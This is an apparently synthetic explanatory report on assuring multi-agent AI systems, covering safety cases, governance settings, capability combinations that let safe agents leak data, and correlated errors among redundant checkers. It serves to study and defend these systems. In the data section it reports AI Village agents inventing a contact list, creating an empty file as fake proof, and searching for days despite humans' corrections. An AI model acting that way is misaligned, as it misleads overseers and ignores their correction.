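# Assurance and Governance of Interacting AI Agents and the Data They Generate

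## What assurance is, and what changes when AI agents work together

Assurance means gathering evidence about a system and arguing from it so that other people can justifiably trust the system for a stated use. Accountants, engineers and regulators practised it long before artificial intelligence. AI makes assurance harder because the most capable models are used for purposes that nobody listed in advance, and because organisations have begun to link these models so that the output of one becomes the input of the next.

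Suppose an insurer uses software to settle small household claims. A storm cuts a customer's power and A$250 worth of food spoils. An intake agent reads the customer's form and extracts the policy number, the date and the amount. An assessment agent checks the policy and the weather records and works out what the insurer owes. A payment agent sends the money.

An agent here is a large language model (AI that produces text and code in reply to text) running inside a software loop. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a framework that the Gradient Institute wrote for the Australian government, breaks the loop into three steps: plan, act, observe. The model writes a plan for making progress on the task, where "plan" means a kind of output and doesn't imply a mind at work. Surrounding software then carries out the next action, such as a query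 to the policy database. The result goes back to the model as input, and the loop starts again. This lets an agent try something different after a failed first attempt, unlike a chatbot that answers once.

The intake agent passes the claim on in what engineers call a handoff. The handoff can be a fixed record, with fields for claim number, policy number, incident date, amount and documents, or a paragraph of ordinary prose. Reid and colleagues illustrate why the choice matters with a travel assistant that sends a booking agent an accurate but incomplete request in plain text. The booking agent fills the gaps with its usual assumptions and buys a business-class ticket from the wrong airport. With a fixed record, the empty field for the departure airport would have stopped the booking until somebody filled it in.

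A multi-agent system consists of two or more agents that can affect each other's actions or information. They don't need to exchange messages, since a shared file is enough. Five copies of the assessment agent that work on separate claims and share nothing they can read or write are five single agents, but they become a multi-agent system if all five can write to the same customer record.

Allianz's *When the storm clears, so should the claim queue* describes a real counterpart to this example, Project Nemo, which the insurer launched in Australia in July 2025 for food-spoilage claims under A$500. The system has seven agents: a planner starts the work, others check data security, cover, weather and signs of fraud, another sets the payout, and an audit agent writes a summary for a member of staff, who makes the payment decision. The steps before that human review take less than five minutes.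 Allianz's 2026 update, *For People. For Pets. For Trust*, reports that overall processing time fell from around seven days to less than one, and that the company's German pet insurance business processed 49.7 per cent of claims in 2025 with full automation. These figures measure speed and volume, but neither account gives an error rate, which a person deciding whether to trust the system would ask for first.

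Nemo is still unusual. Reid and colleagues consulted a selection of companies for their mid-2026 snapshot and found that organisations often had several agents but rarely connected them by design. Where a handoff did occur, a router typically sent a customer's query, with its full context, to one specialist agent, and often only one agent was active at a time. Organisations do have clear reasons to connect more of them, though. An earlier Gradient Institute report, *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2025), gives the example of a new employee joining, where the personnel department's agent has to coordinate with one agent that grants computer access and another that sets up payroll.

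### How an assurance case works

The UK government's *Introduction to AI assurance* (2024) traces the word "assurance" to accountancy and describes the activity as measuring, evaluating and communicating something about a system, process or organisation. ISO/IEC/IEEE's *Systems and software engineering* (2025), the current international vocabulary for the field, defines assurance more narrowly, as "grounds for justified confidence" that a claim has been or will be achieved. Under this definition, assuring a system requires a specific claim about it.

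An assurance case is a document that states the claim and defends it in a form an outsider can audit. Engineers call it a safety case when the claim concerns safety. The claim needs to name a measurable property, a period and the conditions under which it holds. For example, the insurer might claim that for twelve months, on food-spoilage claims under A$500 that customers file through the company's own web form, the system will pay the wrong amount in no more than one claim in 500. "The claims system is safe" is too vague because it specifies none of these things. The conditions matter as much as the error rate because they state the operating setting. If the insurer extends the system to flood damage, the case no longer covers what the system does.

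Next comes the argument, which explains why the evidence supports the claim. Suppose the insurer's engineers identify four ways to a wrong payment: the intake agent misreads the form, a detail changes or disappears in a handoff, the assessment agent misapplies the policy, or the payment agent sends a different sum from the one it received. Write p₁ to p₄ for the share of claims in which each happens. Then

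P(wrong payment) ≤ p₁ + p₂ + p₃ + p₄,

and if each share is at most one in 2,000, the total is at most one in 500. The inequality holds even when the errors tend to occur together. It does need the list to be complete, and a fifth way (the intake agent files the same claim twice after a time-out, say) would break the argument without disturbing any of the four measurements. The measurements must also come from the assembled system. An assessment agent that did well on tidy, hand-typed files may do worse on what the intake agent actually sends.

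Evidence is whatever supports the four numbers, such as results on past claims, an inspection of the payment software, or records of how often staff overturned a decision. ISO/IEC/IEEE call an argument sound only if its conclusion follows from its premises and every premise is true. Practice can fall well short of this standard. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) examined published safety cases for frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose models) and found one in which the claim that a system poses no risk of novel cyberattacks rested directly on evidence, with no argument connecting the two.

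The method came from industries in which a failure can kill people. According to Feakins and colleagues, Britain formally introduced safety cases for nuclear power in 1965. *Introduction to Safety Cases* (Kelly, 2011) lists the Windscale nuclear accident, the Piper Alpha oil platform disaster and the Clapham rail crash among the events that made industry rethink its reliance on prescriptive codes. Some aviation operators adopted safety cases voluntarily, but *Moving From SMS to Safety Case* (Zotov, 2021) noted that aviation regulators did not yet widely require them.

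A safety case can also be worth very little. In *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World*, Haddon-Cave (2017) recalled the loss of a Royal Air Force Nimrod that had a safety case. Leaking fuel met an exposed hot pipe over Afghanistan in 2006, and all 14 people on board died. In his official review of the accident, Haddon-Cave warned that starting a case from the conclusion that the aircraft is acceptably safe can turn it into a self-fulfilling prophecy. Safety engineers call the result "paper safety". To guard against this, Feakins and colleagues recommend starting the case with the first design decisions, tying it to a running assessment of hazards, and revising it until the system is retired.

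### Four assumptions that no longer hold

Older assurance depends on a listed purpose, a stable design, a clear boundary and one accountable owner. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes how heavily aerospace, rail and nuclear engineering rely on the first three. Engineers build to a precise specification, search systematically for hazards, and then freeze the design, so the justification remains valid until the next change.

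A list of intended purposes no longer covers everything the system might do, because developers discover much of what a general-purpose model can do only after training it, and a chain of agents can assemble a sequence of steps that none of their designers wrote down. The design is not fixed either, because a vendor can update the model underlying the insurer's agents without notice. Each agent's behaviour also varies with what the others send it. The system's boundary is harder to define, because a model behaves differently with different prompts, tools and documents, and a customer who files a claim through their own agent adds a component that the insurer has never examined. Ownership is split between the model's developer, the agent's supplier and the insurer, and it becomes less clear when agents delegate. *Clawed and Dangerous* (2026), a study of the security of open agent systems,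 describes authority passing from user to planner to memory to tool with "uncertain fidelity" at each step.

Reid and colleagues report that many agent systems never get past the experimental stage because risk assessors will not approve behaviour they can neither list nor predict. The usual remedy is to narrow what the agents may do until a conventional assessment fits. Nemo seems to be an example, since it handles a single type of loss, has an A$500 limit and leaves the final decision to a human. For broader agents, the framework describes two possible alternatives. One is to approve each plan instead of approving the agent once. The other is to treat the agent like an apprentice and let evidence accumulate, although an AI, unlike an apprentice, cannot be held accountable for what it does.

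Researchers disagree about how much of the traditional safety-case method applies to AI. Lee and colleagues argue that AI needs its own templates and continual updating, though they concede that traditional safety cases already handled probabilities, human operators and gradual drift. Feakins and colleagues think the established methods carry over and that AI developers have mostly failed to use them. They argue that published cases for frontier models rely too heavily on release tests that found nothing alarming. People trust an aircraft engine, they point out, because of engineering decisions made throughout its development, of which testing is only one step. Both positions require somebody to keep revising the case. There is less settled practice for this than one might expect. The ISO/IEC/IEEE vocabulary expressly excludes assurance of a service in continuous operation, such as a claims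 system.

### Three settings for governing linked agents

An operator is the organisation that deploys an agent and answers for it. How far an operator can make these assumptions hold again depends on who else has agents in the system. Reid and colleagues sort deployments by the minimum set of common rules that binds any two interacting agents.

Under singular governance, one organisation governs every agent. The insurer's three agents are an example, even if they run on an outside company's model. The insurer can set the format of each handoff, log every step and switch off the whole system.

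Under federated governance, several organisations run agents under rules they have negotiated or accepted from a platform. The insurer's assessment agent would be in this setting if it dealt with repair firms' agents. The insurer could not inspect a repair firm's agent or see its logs, but a contract could specify what each field in a message means, which records both sides keep and who pays for a mistake. Reid and colleagues also list Nemo here, as a service that trusted customers or their AI browsers connect to after accepting its terms of use.

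In open environments, agents interact without a common authority, so it is sensible to start from distrust. An operator can restrict its own agent so tightly that a hostile counterpart gains little from it. Otherwise, the operator has to rely on voluntary standards and public infrastructure, such as registries that establish who runs an agent. The framework describes most of that infrastructure as immature.

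The insurer has fewer controls in each successive setting, while the earlier risks carry over. There is also less evidence from practice. Walmart, for example, already uses agents to negotiate with suppliers, but humans still negotiate for the suppliers, so negotiation between two agents remains a projection.

Reid and colleagues write that an organisation enters a wider setting by choosing to operate there. But they also warn that a system built for human customers changes category when a customer sends an agent instead. An insurer with a public web form may therefore already be in the open setting without anyone at the company having decided to enter it. Its assurance case would then describe three agents and omit the fourth, which belongs to the customer.

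### The data that agents leave behind

Agents also generate data in two ways, the first of which is deliberate. An insurer with few proven frauds on file might have a model invent several thousand fraudulent claims, then use them to train or test the assessment agent. These claims are synthetic data, meaning data produced by a model or simulation rather than recorded from people or the world. Synthetic data can also test people. Reid and colleagues suggest slipping outputs known to be bad into human reviewers' queue to measure how many they catch.

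The second route is through agents' ordinary work. They write logs, notes on customer files, shared documents and posts on the public web, which other agents read even though nobody requested them as data. Reid and colleagues recount a case from the AI Village, a public experiment in which models from several companies share a digital workspace. In mid-2025, OpenAI's o3 referred to a list of 93 contacts that did not exist. When asked to look up the list, another agent, Claude Sonnet, created an empty file with a matching name. The agents then treated the file as proof that the list was real, and four of them spent four days searching for it while humans repeatedly told them there was nothing to find.

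A record of provenance (where a piece of data came from, what made it and what has happened to it since) would have distinguished that empty file from a genuine export. Provenance matters even more because a by-product can later become training data. If the insurer trains next year's assessment agent on this year's closed claims, the new agent will learn any systematic mistakes in them.

The choices that allow such a mistake, about file formats, logging and write permissions, are made long before it surfaces. The Global Commission on Responsible AI in the Military Domain has adopted the phrase "responsible by design", which means building legal, ethical and safety requirements into a system and its institutions from the start of development and throughout the system's life. Allianz describes a commercial version in which it registers each AI use early and reassesses the risks at every stage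 up to decommissioning.

Several kinds of evidence bear on whether trust in linked agents is justified, and each addresses a different question. Theory can establish whether, under given conditions, safe parts guarantee a safe whole. Tests of a model show how it behaved on the tasks the testers chose. Controlled experiments with several agents can show whether a particular link, rule or incentive causes a failure. Observation of agents in use shows which failures occur outside the laboratory, but seldom how often. Training experiments measure how generated data affects the models that learn from it. Studies of model-written tests and model graders examine how reliable the measurements that rely on them are. Separately, laws, standards and official guidance determine what an operator has to show, and to whom.

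## Theory: why safe parts need not make a safe system

An insurer that has tested each of its agents separately cannot conclude from those tests alone that the agents are safe together. *Safety is Non-Compositional* (Spera, March 2026) proves this formally for systems in which some results require several capabilities at once. "Non-compositional" here means that safe parts can form an unsafe whole.

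### A forbidden result that needs two agents

Suppose the insurer's assessment agent can read customers' bank details but cannot send anything outside the company, while a correspondence agent can email anyone but cannot open financial records. The insurer forbids bank details from leaving the company. A reviewer who examines each agent separately passes both, because the first cannot send the details and the second has no access to them. Once the two agents share a folder, the assessment agent can save bank details where the correspondence agent can read and email them, even though neither agent has changed since the review.

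Call reading the details a, sending email b and the leak f. Spera would write the danger as a rule, {a, b} → {f}: wherever a and b are both present, f becomes reachable. The closure of a set of capabilities, written cl, is the set itself plus everything the rules make reachable from it. One finds it by applying the rules until nothing new appears. A set is safe if its closure contains nothing forbidden. Here

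cl({a}) = {a}, cl({b}) = {b}, but cl({a, b}) = {a, b, f}.

So a is safe, b is safe, and the two together are not. That is the whole proof.

The theorem applies only if the forbidden result needs at least two capabilities jointly, no single agent holds all of them, and the agents can pool what they hold. Spera also assumes that an agent keeps any capability it has. The theorem states only that some safe sets of capabilities combine into an unsafe one, and many combinations are harmless. If the insurer's two agents could share nothing, the leak could not happen.

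Engineers have traditionally drawn such dependencies as a graph, with an arrow from one capability to another when having the first is enough to get the second. Such a graph cannot show the leak correctly, because drawing arrows from a to f and from b to f makes each agent look dangerous on its own, while leaving them out makes the pair look safe. In any such graph, whatever is reachable from a and b together is already reachable from one of them, so joining two safe sets always gives a safe set. Spera therefore uses a hypergraph, where a single arrow can start from several capabilities. Spera acknowledges that one could instead add an artificial node meaning "a and b together" to the ordinary graph, but somebody would first have to notice that the combination matters.

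Testing the agents two at a time would catch this leak but not every leak. If the company's mail filter blocked account numbers, and only a third agent could switch the filter off, every pair would pass the test even though the three agents together could leak the numbers.

Spera's example has only three nodes and one rule, and Spera argues that such a minimal case shows the problem to be structural, so better-built components cannot remove it. Spera concedes that the mathematics is not new, since logicians know the same behaviour in other rule systems and security specialists have studied combinations of harmless permissions for decades. The example is convincing against the argument that "every component passed, so the system is safe", because a single counterexample makes that argument invalid. It gives no reason to think that a particular system is dangerous.

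The more serious limitation is that the theorem covers what a system can reach, not how likely it is to get there. A leak that would occur on every tenth claim and one that would need a thousand coincidences look the same in the closure. Spera lists a version with probabilities as an open problem. The paper offers some evidence that joint requirements are common. Of 900 recorded tool-use tasks from two public benchmarks, 42.6 per cent contained at least one step that needed several earlier results together. An automated rule did part of the labelling, however, and these were ordinary steps, such as booking a flight, which needs both a price and a visa check, so the figure does not measure how often harmful combinations occur.

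The insurer can also use the framework to list the smallest sets of capabilities that lead to a forbidden result. A group of agents is unsafe exactly when its pooled capabilities contain one of those sets, and the insurer could check for this whenever it connects a new agent. The check covers only the rules that somebody has written down. The list of four ways to a wrong payment in the insurer's assurance case has the same weakness.

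One of Spera's further results is wrong. The paper states that capabilities bring diminishing returns, meaning that adding one to a larger set never unlocks more than adding it to a smaller set. But in the paper's own counterexample, adding b to an empty set yields one capability, while adding b to {a} yields two. The error doesn't affect the main theorem, but it invalidates the paper's guarantee for a quick step-by-step method of choosing capabilities.

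### Guarantees that depend on inputs

Long before language models, engineers addressed this problem with assume-guarantee reasoning, in which they write a contract for each part. The contract contains an assumption about what the part receives and a guarantee about what it does when the assumption holds. For the payment agent, the assumption might be that the record holds a verified policy number and the amount owed after the excess (the share of a loss that the customer bears), and the guarantee might be that the agent sends exactly that amount to the account on file.

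For a chain of parts to work, each part's guarantee has to satisfy the next part's assumption. Suppose the assessment agent's contract guarantees a correct figure for the loss before the excess is deducted, but the next agent's contract assumes the excess has already been deducted. Each agent can then fulfil its own contract while the customer still receives too much. Tests of either agent alone would miss the mistake, but a reviewer could find it by comparing the two contracts.

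Contracts can also prevent the leak of bank details, for example by guaranteeing that the assessment agent never writes account numbers to a shared folder. But an engineer has to think of the leak before writing that guarantee. As Spera points out, the danger in the theorem comes from two components that both behave correctly, so it can arise even if every existing guarantee holds.

*A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required* (Bensalem, Dong and colleagues, May 2026) adapts the assume-guarantee method to agents built on language models. Such an agent can produce different plans from the same instruction, so each guarantee holds only with a stated probability. The paper divides the checks on a single agent into three layers, according to when the information each check needs becomes available.

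In their example, a caregiver tells a care-home robot to visit Rooms 12, 15 and 18, check on the residents and bring water if needed, without disturbing anyone's rest. Before the robot observes anything, the user layer checks whether the caregiver has the authority to give the order and whether the plan includes the water and respects rest periods. The operational layer compares the robot's surroundings with the conditions for which engineers certified it. It blocks the visit to Room 15, where a clinical procedure is under way, and sets a speed limit for a dim corridor. The functional layer acts while the robot is moving and stops it when a resident steps into its path.

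Bensalem and colleagues argue that an adequate design needs at least these three stages, because nobody can check a room before observing it or a movement before it begins. They say that a single program running all the checks in order would still contain the three layers, but with the boundaries hidden from auditors. The word "required" in their title is therefore partly a matter of definition, but the arithmetic that follows does not depend on it.

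Suppose three parts work in sequence, and each breaks its guarantee in at most 1 per cent of the cases in which its inputs meet its assumption. Take every case where something went wrong and file it under the first guarantee that broke. All the earlier guarantees held, so the part in question received acceptable inputs and its 1 per cent limit applies. Each of the three files therefore contains at most 1 per cent of all cases, and

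P(failure) ≤ 0.01 + 0.01 + 0.01 = 0.03.

Like the sum in the insurer's assurance case, this bound holds whether or not the failures are independent. If they were independent, the failure rate would be 1 − 0.99³, or 2.97 per cent, which is barely below the bound. If all three guarantees always broke on the same cases, the rate would be 1 per cent. In a chain where one break is enough to cause a failure, shared weaknesses make the true failure rate lower than the bound.

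The argument requires the first part's assumption to hold. Suppose the intake agent's contract assumes a person filling in the company's own form, but 10 per cent of claims now come from customers' agents that describe losses in ways nobody tested. The contract guarantees nothing about those claims. In the worst case they all fail, and the bound rises from 3 per cent to about 13 per cent. If every claim came from such agents, there would be no bound. Retesting the insurer's own agents with the old form would not reveal the problem.

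Bensalem and colleagues propose contracts whose guarantees weaken gradually as inputs drift from the assumption. This requires a measure of the distance between behaviours, and they acknowledge that no adequate measure exists yet for the meanings that language models handle. The bound on the whole system's safety can also be too loose to be useful. In their illustration the three layers hold with probabilities of 95, 90 and 92 per cent, which guarantees only that the robot is safe at least 77 per cent of the time. A new version of the underlying model means estimating all three figures again.

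The framework also covers only a single agent. Its user layer checks a request from one human but does not certify anything about messages from other agents. Extending the three-layer design to multiple agents would need another layer that traces each incoming instruction back to a person with the authority to give it.

### Accidents in complex, tightly linked systems

Contracts depend on engineers being able to foresee how the parts will interact. The sociologist Charles Perrow doubted that they could for some technologies. He first formulated his theory after the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant and developed it in his book *Normal Accidents* (1984). The blog post *High reliability organizations* (2019) quotes his verdict on that accident: "The system caused the accident, not the operators".

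Perrow singled out two properties, interactive complexity and tight coupling, which *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* (Dulac, Marais and Leveson, 2011) defines more clearly than he did. Interactive complexity is the potential for components to interact in unplanned ways that operators cannot see or immediately understand. Tight coupling means that the parts depend on each other so closely that a change in one rapidly affects the rest. Coupling is often tight because of time constraints. AHRQ PSNet's *Normal Accidents*, a US health agency's summary of Perrow's book, describes processes that must finish within a certain period once they have begun, and suggests that many health care organisations are complex but only hospitals are tightly coupled.

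In a system with both properties, small faults can combine unexpectedly and spread before anyone understands them. Perrow called the resulting accidents "normal" because they follow from the system's design, not because they are frequent. He also warned that safety devices add complexity. Dulac and colleagues give the example of the Fermi demonstration reactor in Michigan. In 1966, a piece of zirconium that engineers had installed there as an extra safety feature broke off and blocked the coolant, and part of the core melted.

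Todd La Porte, Karlene Roberts and other researchers replied by studying organisations that ran hazardous operations for long periods with few accidents, such as air traffic control and aircraft carriers. They called these high-reliability organisations and attributed their good safety records to how people worked, including close attention to small failures, a reluctance to simplify, and a willingness to let experienced front-line staff depart from the rules in a crisis.

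In *Moving Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* (2009), Leveson, Dulac and colleagues criticized both accounts. Perrow had classed nuclear weapons and aircraft as complex, tightly coupled systems, yet no nuclear weapon had detonated by accident in more than 60 years and commercial aviation had a very low accident rate. Mining, which ranked fairly low on his chart, was historically very dangerous. Perrow admitted that he might have inferred how tightly coupled an industry was from how often it had accidents, which would make the theory circular.

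Like Perrow, the high-reliability researchers called systems tightly coupled without defining the term carefully. By engineers' definitions, most of the systems they studied were not tightly coupled. Leveson and colleagues argue that air traffic control is safe because its designers loosened the coupling. The designers divided the sky into sectors, limited what can happen when one controller hands an aircraft to another, and kept aircraft far enough apart for a controller to correct a mistake in time.

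This criticism is the most useful part of the debate for software agents because it treats coupling as something designers choose. An insurer can hold payments for an hour, cap the daily total, accept only fixed records at each handoff and restrict who writes to shared files. In Allianz's Project Nemo, the staff member who makes the payment decision provides this kind of slack. These measures all slow work down or make it less flexible, so companies are tempted to remove them. Dulac and colleagues likewise argue that designers across engineering accept tight coupling because it often adds functions and efficiency.

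Perrow's warning about unexpected interactions also applies to AI agents. *EAIR* (2026), a classification of interaction risks in companies' agent systems, lists normal accidents among the ideas from organisation theory that anticipated several of its categories. Leveson, a systems engineer, told the trade magazine Control that accidents increasingly happen "even though nothing failed", because of problems in the design and in how components interact. Similarly, the AI Village agents spent four days searching for a list that never existed, and a file whose name matched the request was enough to keep them searching.

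The high-reliability school's advice transfers less well. La Porte and Paula Consolini described people who know "almost everything technical about what they are doing", but nobody knows language models that well. Letting experienced staff bend a rule in a crisis also depends on their judgement and on the organisation's ability to hold them to account afterwards, and an organisation can't count on either with an agent.

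Many agents can also be copies or close relatives of the same model, a property that played little part in Perrow's scheme. *Systemic Risks of Interacting AI* (2025) uses "strong coupling" for agents that are too close and too similar. It is better to distinguish closeness from similarity, because two copies of a model may make the same mistake without exchanging any messages. This matters most when one copy is supposed to check the other.

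### Three checkers and a shared mistake

Suppose the insurer adds three checkers that each approve or reject a proposed payment, and it follows the majority. Each checker is wrong on 10 per cent of claims. If their errors are independent, the majority is wrong when exactly two err or when all three do:

3 × 0.1² × 0.9 + 0.1³ = 0.028, or 2.8 per cent.

Now suppose that half of each checker's error rate comes from a shared cause, such as a misleading sentence in the policy. On 5 per cent of claims the shared cause makes all three wrong. On the other 95 per cent each errs independently with probability q = 0.05/0.95, or about 0.053, which keeps every checker's own error rate at 10 per cent. The majority is then wrong with probability

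0.05 + 0.95 × (3q² − 2q³) ≈ 0.058, or 5.8 per cent.

If the checkers always err together, voting leaves the error rate at 10 per cent. The same method gives the figures for five checkers and for a unanimous error by three.

| How errors arise | Majority of three wrong | Majority of five wrong | All three wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independently | 2.8% | 0.9% | 0.1% |
| Half from a shared cause | 5.8% | 5.1% | 5.0% |
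| Always together | 10% | 10% | 10% |

Extra checkers help a great deal if their errors are independent but very little otherwise, because no number of votes can bring the error rate below the 5 per cent that comes from the shared cause. Unanimity is also weaker evidence than it appears, since all three checkers are wrong at once about 50 times as often in the middle row as in the top row. An insurer that measured each checker separately would find a 10 per cent error rate in every row. To tell the cases apart, it would have to count how often two checkers err on the same claim, which happens on 1 per cent of claims if errors are independent and about 5.3 per cent with the shared cause.

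Correlation between failures therefore lowers the chance of harm in a chain, where any one failure is enough to cause it, but raises that chance in a vote, which works only if the checkers fail at different times.

Software engineers once hoped that separate development would provide this independence. In N-version programming, several teams write the same program from one specification without consulting each other, all the versions run on each input, and the system uses the majority output. *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) tested whether versions written this way fail independently. Students at two universities wrote 27 programs that read simulated radar data and decided whether to launch an interceptor missile. Each program had to pass 200 tests to enter the experiment. Knight and Leveson then ran all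 27 on one million random inputs and compared their output with that of a carefully tested reference program.

The individual programs were very reliable. Six never failed, and 23 of the 27 were right on more than 99.9 per cent of inputs. If the programs had failed independently at their individual rates, two or more would have been expected to fail together on about 126 inputs. Knight and Leveson observed 1,255 such inputs, including two on which eight programs failed. Some programmers had separately made the same mistakes in reasoning. For instance, one can test whether three points lie on a straight line by checking whether the angle at one of them is 0 or 180 degrees, and more than one programmer forgot the 180-degree case.

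The experiment used one problem and fairly short programs, mostly written by people with little professional experience. Supporters of N-version programming criticised it, and in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* the two researchers accused some of them of misdescribing the work. They had concluded only that voting may deliver less reliability than a calculation that assumes independent failures predicts, not that voting never works.

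In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the experiment with AI agents as the programmers. They combined five agent systems, 23 models and three programming languages, and 48 of the 69 resulting programs passed the entry tests. Two or more programs failed together on 429 of a million inputs, against an expected 115. The most common mistake was in deciding whether three points fit inside a given circle. Many programs computed the circle through all three points, which is sometimes larger than the smallest circle that contains them. Programs written by different companies' agents and in different languages often failed on exactly the same inputs.

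Voting still cut the average number of failures from 387 for a single program to 131 for a majority of three, and 11,844 of the 17,296 possible trios never failed. Much of this gain came from the 27 programs that never failed and from outvoting a single bad program, which produced more than half of all the individual failures. Any trio with at least two of the 27 always votes correctly, which accounts for 10,296 of the perfect trios. Voting was much less effective against mistakes that the programs shared, and the worst trios still failed on 419 inputs.

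These results are about programs, which behave the same way each time they run. Checkers that are language models may share errors for additional reasons, such as overlapping training data, so Bensalem and colleagues expect that using different models for different layers would reduce the correlation between the layers' errors but not eliminate it.

Redundancy can also change how people behave. The space shuttle Challenger had a backup for the O-ring seal that failed in 1986. According to Leveson and colleagues, the primary seal's failure led the backup to fail too, and confidence in the two seals had contributed to the decision to launch in cold weather. A manager who believes the 2.8 per cent figure might likewise raise the payment limit or remove the human reviewer.

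### What theory leaves to measurement

One valid counterexample is enough for theory to show that an inference is invalid, but how often that inference leads to an actual failure is an empirical question. Spera's theorem holds both for a company that leaks bank details every week and for one that never will. The 3 per cent bound requires three failure rates measured on inputs like those the agents will actually receive, and the vote requires a measured share of common errors. More elaborate mathematics does not remove this dependence on measurement. *Biological Motifs for Agentic Control* (Banu, 2026) proves limits on the errors that redundant checks let through and explicitly includes the correlation between the checks, but someone still has to measure that correlation.

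Butler and Finelli of NASA argued in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that, at the extremely low failure rates life-critical software needs, experiments cannot establish that failures are independent, and that the informal arguments for independence are too weak to justify assuming it. An insurer that tolerates one wrong payment in 500 is in an easier position, because its checkers would share errors often enough for it to count them by testing the checkers on past claims.

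## What tests of a general-purpose model can show

An insurer can test its checkers on past claims because it knows what a claim looks like and what the right payment was. A general-purpose agent has no fixed set of tasks, so problems arise even before testing starts.

### The sign-off problem

Reid and colleagues report that risk assessors often delay agent systems whose activities they cannot list. Conventional risk management requires such a list before each new activity begins. Reid and colleagues cite a practitioner's blog post for this requirement, not a survey of risk departments, but the cautious deployments they found are consistent with it.

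Suppose the insurer wants an agent that handles anything a customer asks about a policy. An assessor can list requests such as address changes, cancellations and complaints. But a customer might also ask the agent to draft a letter to a landlord or explain how a court order affects the cover. These requests may be harmless, but the assessor never approved them.

The usual remedy is to narrow what the agent does. Companies that Reid and colleagues consulted use customer-facing agents to extract facts from submitted documents, or to answer queries from an operating handbook and refuse when no relevant source turns up. This works, but it loses the flexibility that made an agent attractive. The remaining work is mostly procedural, and some of it needs only a fixed sequence of calls to a model, not an agent. Narrowing a company's own agent also does not restrict the agents that customers send.

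Even a narrow agent needs testing, because the range of things people write in a claim form is still open.

### What a clean record proves

Imagine that the insurer runs its system on n past claims and finds no wrong payment. If the true error rate is p and the claims are independent, the chance of such a clean record is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95 per cent upper bound is the error rate at which a clean record would have had only a 5 per cent chance:

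(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05.

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so

p ≈ 3/n.

Statisticians call this the rule of three. After 3,000 runs without an error, the error rate could still be as high as 0.1 per cent. At that rate, a system that runs a million times a day would fail 1,000 times a day. The true rate may be far lower, but 3,000 runs are too few to show it.

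The insurer's assurance case allows one wrong payment in 500, and supporting that limit takes 1,500 claims with no wrong payments. A single wrong payment raises the bound to about 4.7/n, or 0.32 per cent, and the insurer would then need about 2,400 claims in total, with no further error, to meet its limit. Testing the assembled system also takes fewer claims here than testing its parts. To show separately that each of the four ways a wrong payment can happen occurs in at most one claim in 2,000, the insurer would need 6,000 claims without any of them.

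The rule depends on three assumptions that are hard to meet with agents: every run is an independent trial, the system stays the same, and the test cases come from the same mix as the cases in use.

The 3,000 runs may not be independent. If they consist of 30 claims run 100 times each, and failures depend mostly on the claim, the insurer effectively has about 30 trials and a bound of nearly 10 per cent. Memory causes a different problem, because a note that an agent saves during one run can change what it does in the next.

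### Right once and right every time

*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026), which Google researchers published in November, shows how unevenly models fail. It contains 544 easy questions in 136 groups of four. The questions in each group test the same elementary skill with different names, order or layout. One question shows a picture of coffee mugs and asks how many of those in front have no steam. The researchers asked each of 18 models every question six times, without tools.

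From these answers they estimated how often a model answers correctly on a single try and how often it would answer all four questions in a group correctly four times each, for 16 correct answers in all. The five best models scored between 96 and 98 per cent on a single try but averaged 85.8 per cent on the stricter measure. Small gaps between models also widened on the stricter measure. Claude Opus 5.5 trailed GPT-6.2 Astra by 6.6 percentage points on single tries and by 29.4 points when every answer had to be right.

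Astra gave 16 correct answers in a row 92.4 per cent of the time because its errors were concentrated on a few questions. If its tries had been independent, its single-try accuracy of 97.8 per cent would have produced such a run only 70 per cent of the time. Across all the models, about half of the shortfall came from questions that a model got wrong on all six tries, and the rest from questions that it sometimes got right. Repeated runs reveal inconsistent answers but add almost no information about consistent errors, which a tester finds only by trying new cases.

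A model can pass a test question and still fail a new one that is almost the same. In one group of four near-identical questions on spatial reasoning, 15 of the 18 models failed the same question, but the models made few errors on the other three. A tester who picked one of the four at random would have missed the problem three times out of four.

The scores don't estimate how often models fail on everyday requests, because the researchers kept only questions that at least one model had got wrong during the writing. People answered 90.8 per cent of the sampled questions correctly, but nobody tested whether they would do so every time. Each question involves a single turn, without tools or other agents.

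Errors in visual perception accounted for 73 per cent of the wrong answers. On the strict measure, the nine best models scored 83 to 97 per cent on text-only groups but 64 to 89 per cent on groups with images. An insurer can therefore rely more on an intake agent that reads typed fields than on one that counts spoiled items in a photograph.

### A system that does not stay still

Test results depend on a model's settings as well as on the model itself. Kelly and colleagues also varied reasoning effort, which controls how much text a model generates before it answers. At low effort, Astra's single-try score fell by only about three points, to 94.9 per cent, but its strict score fell from 92.4 to 74.3 per cent. If an operator tests at high effort and then lowers the setting to save money, it is running a different system from the one it tested, and a single-try test would barely show the difference.

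A provider can replace a model after an operator has tested it, so the operator's test record may describe a model its customers no longer use. Gemini 3.5 Flash was one of the models the researchers used to select question variants, but before the final evaluation its provider had withdrawn it and was routing requests to Gemini 3.6 Flash. In its earlier report on risk analysis, the Gradient Institute (2025) says that rewording a prompt or adding a tool also in effect produces a different agent.

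Research has paid little attention to how long evidence stays valid. *Beyond Component Testing* (Mirto, D'Agati and colleagues, 2026) sorted 262 papers on validating agents by their main concern and found 105 about behaviour and 14 about validity over time. The imbalance is large, although only one person screened the papers and the counts measure the volume of research, not its quality.

The mix of cases also changes, sometimes because people change it on purpose. Honest customers might use a certain confusing phrase once in a million claims, so a test of 3,000 claims would almost certainly miss it. A fraudster who discovers that the phrase triggers a payment can send it a thousand times in a day. The rule of three doesn't bound the failure rate when someone chooses the inputs after finding the weakness.

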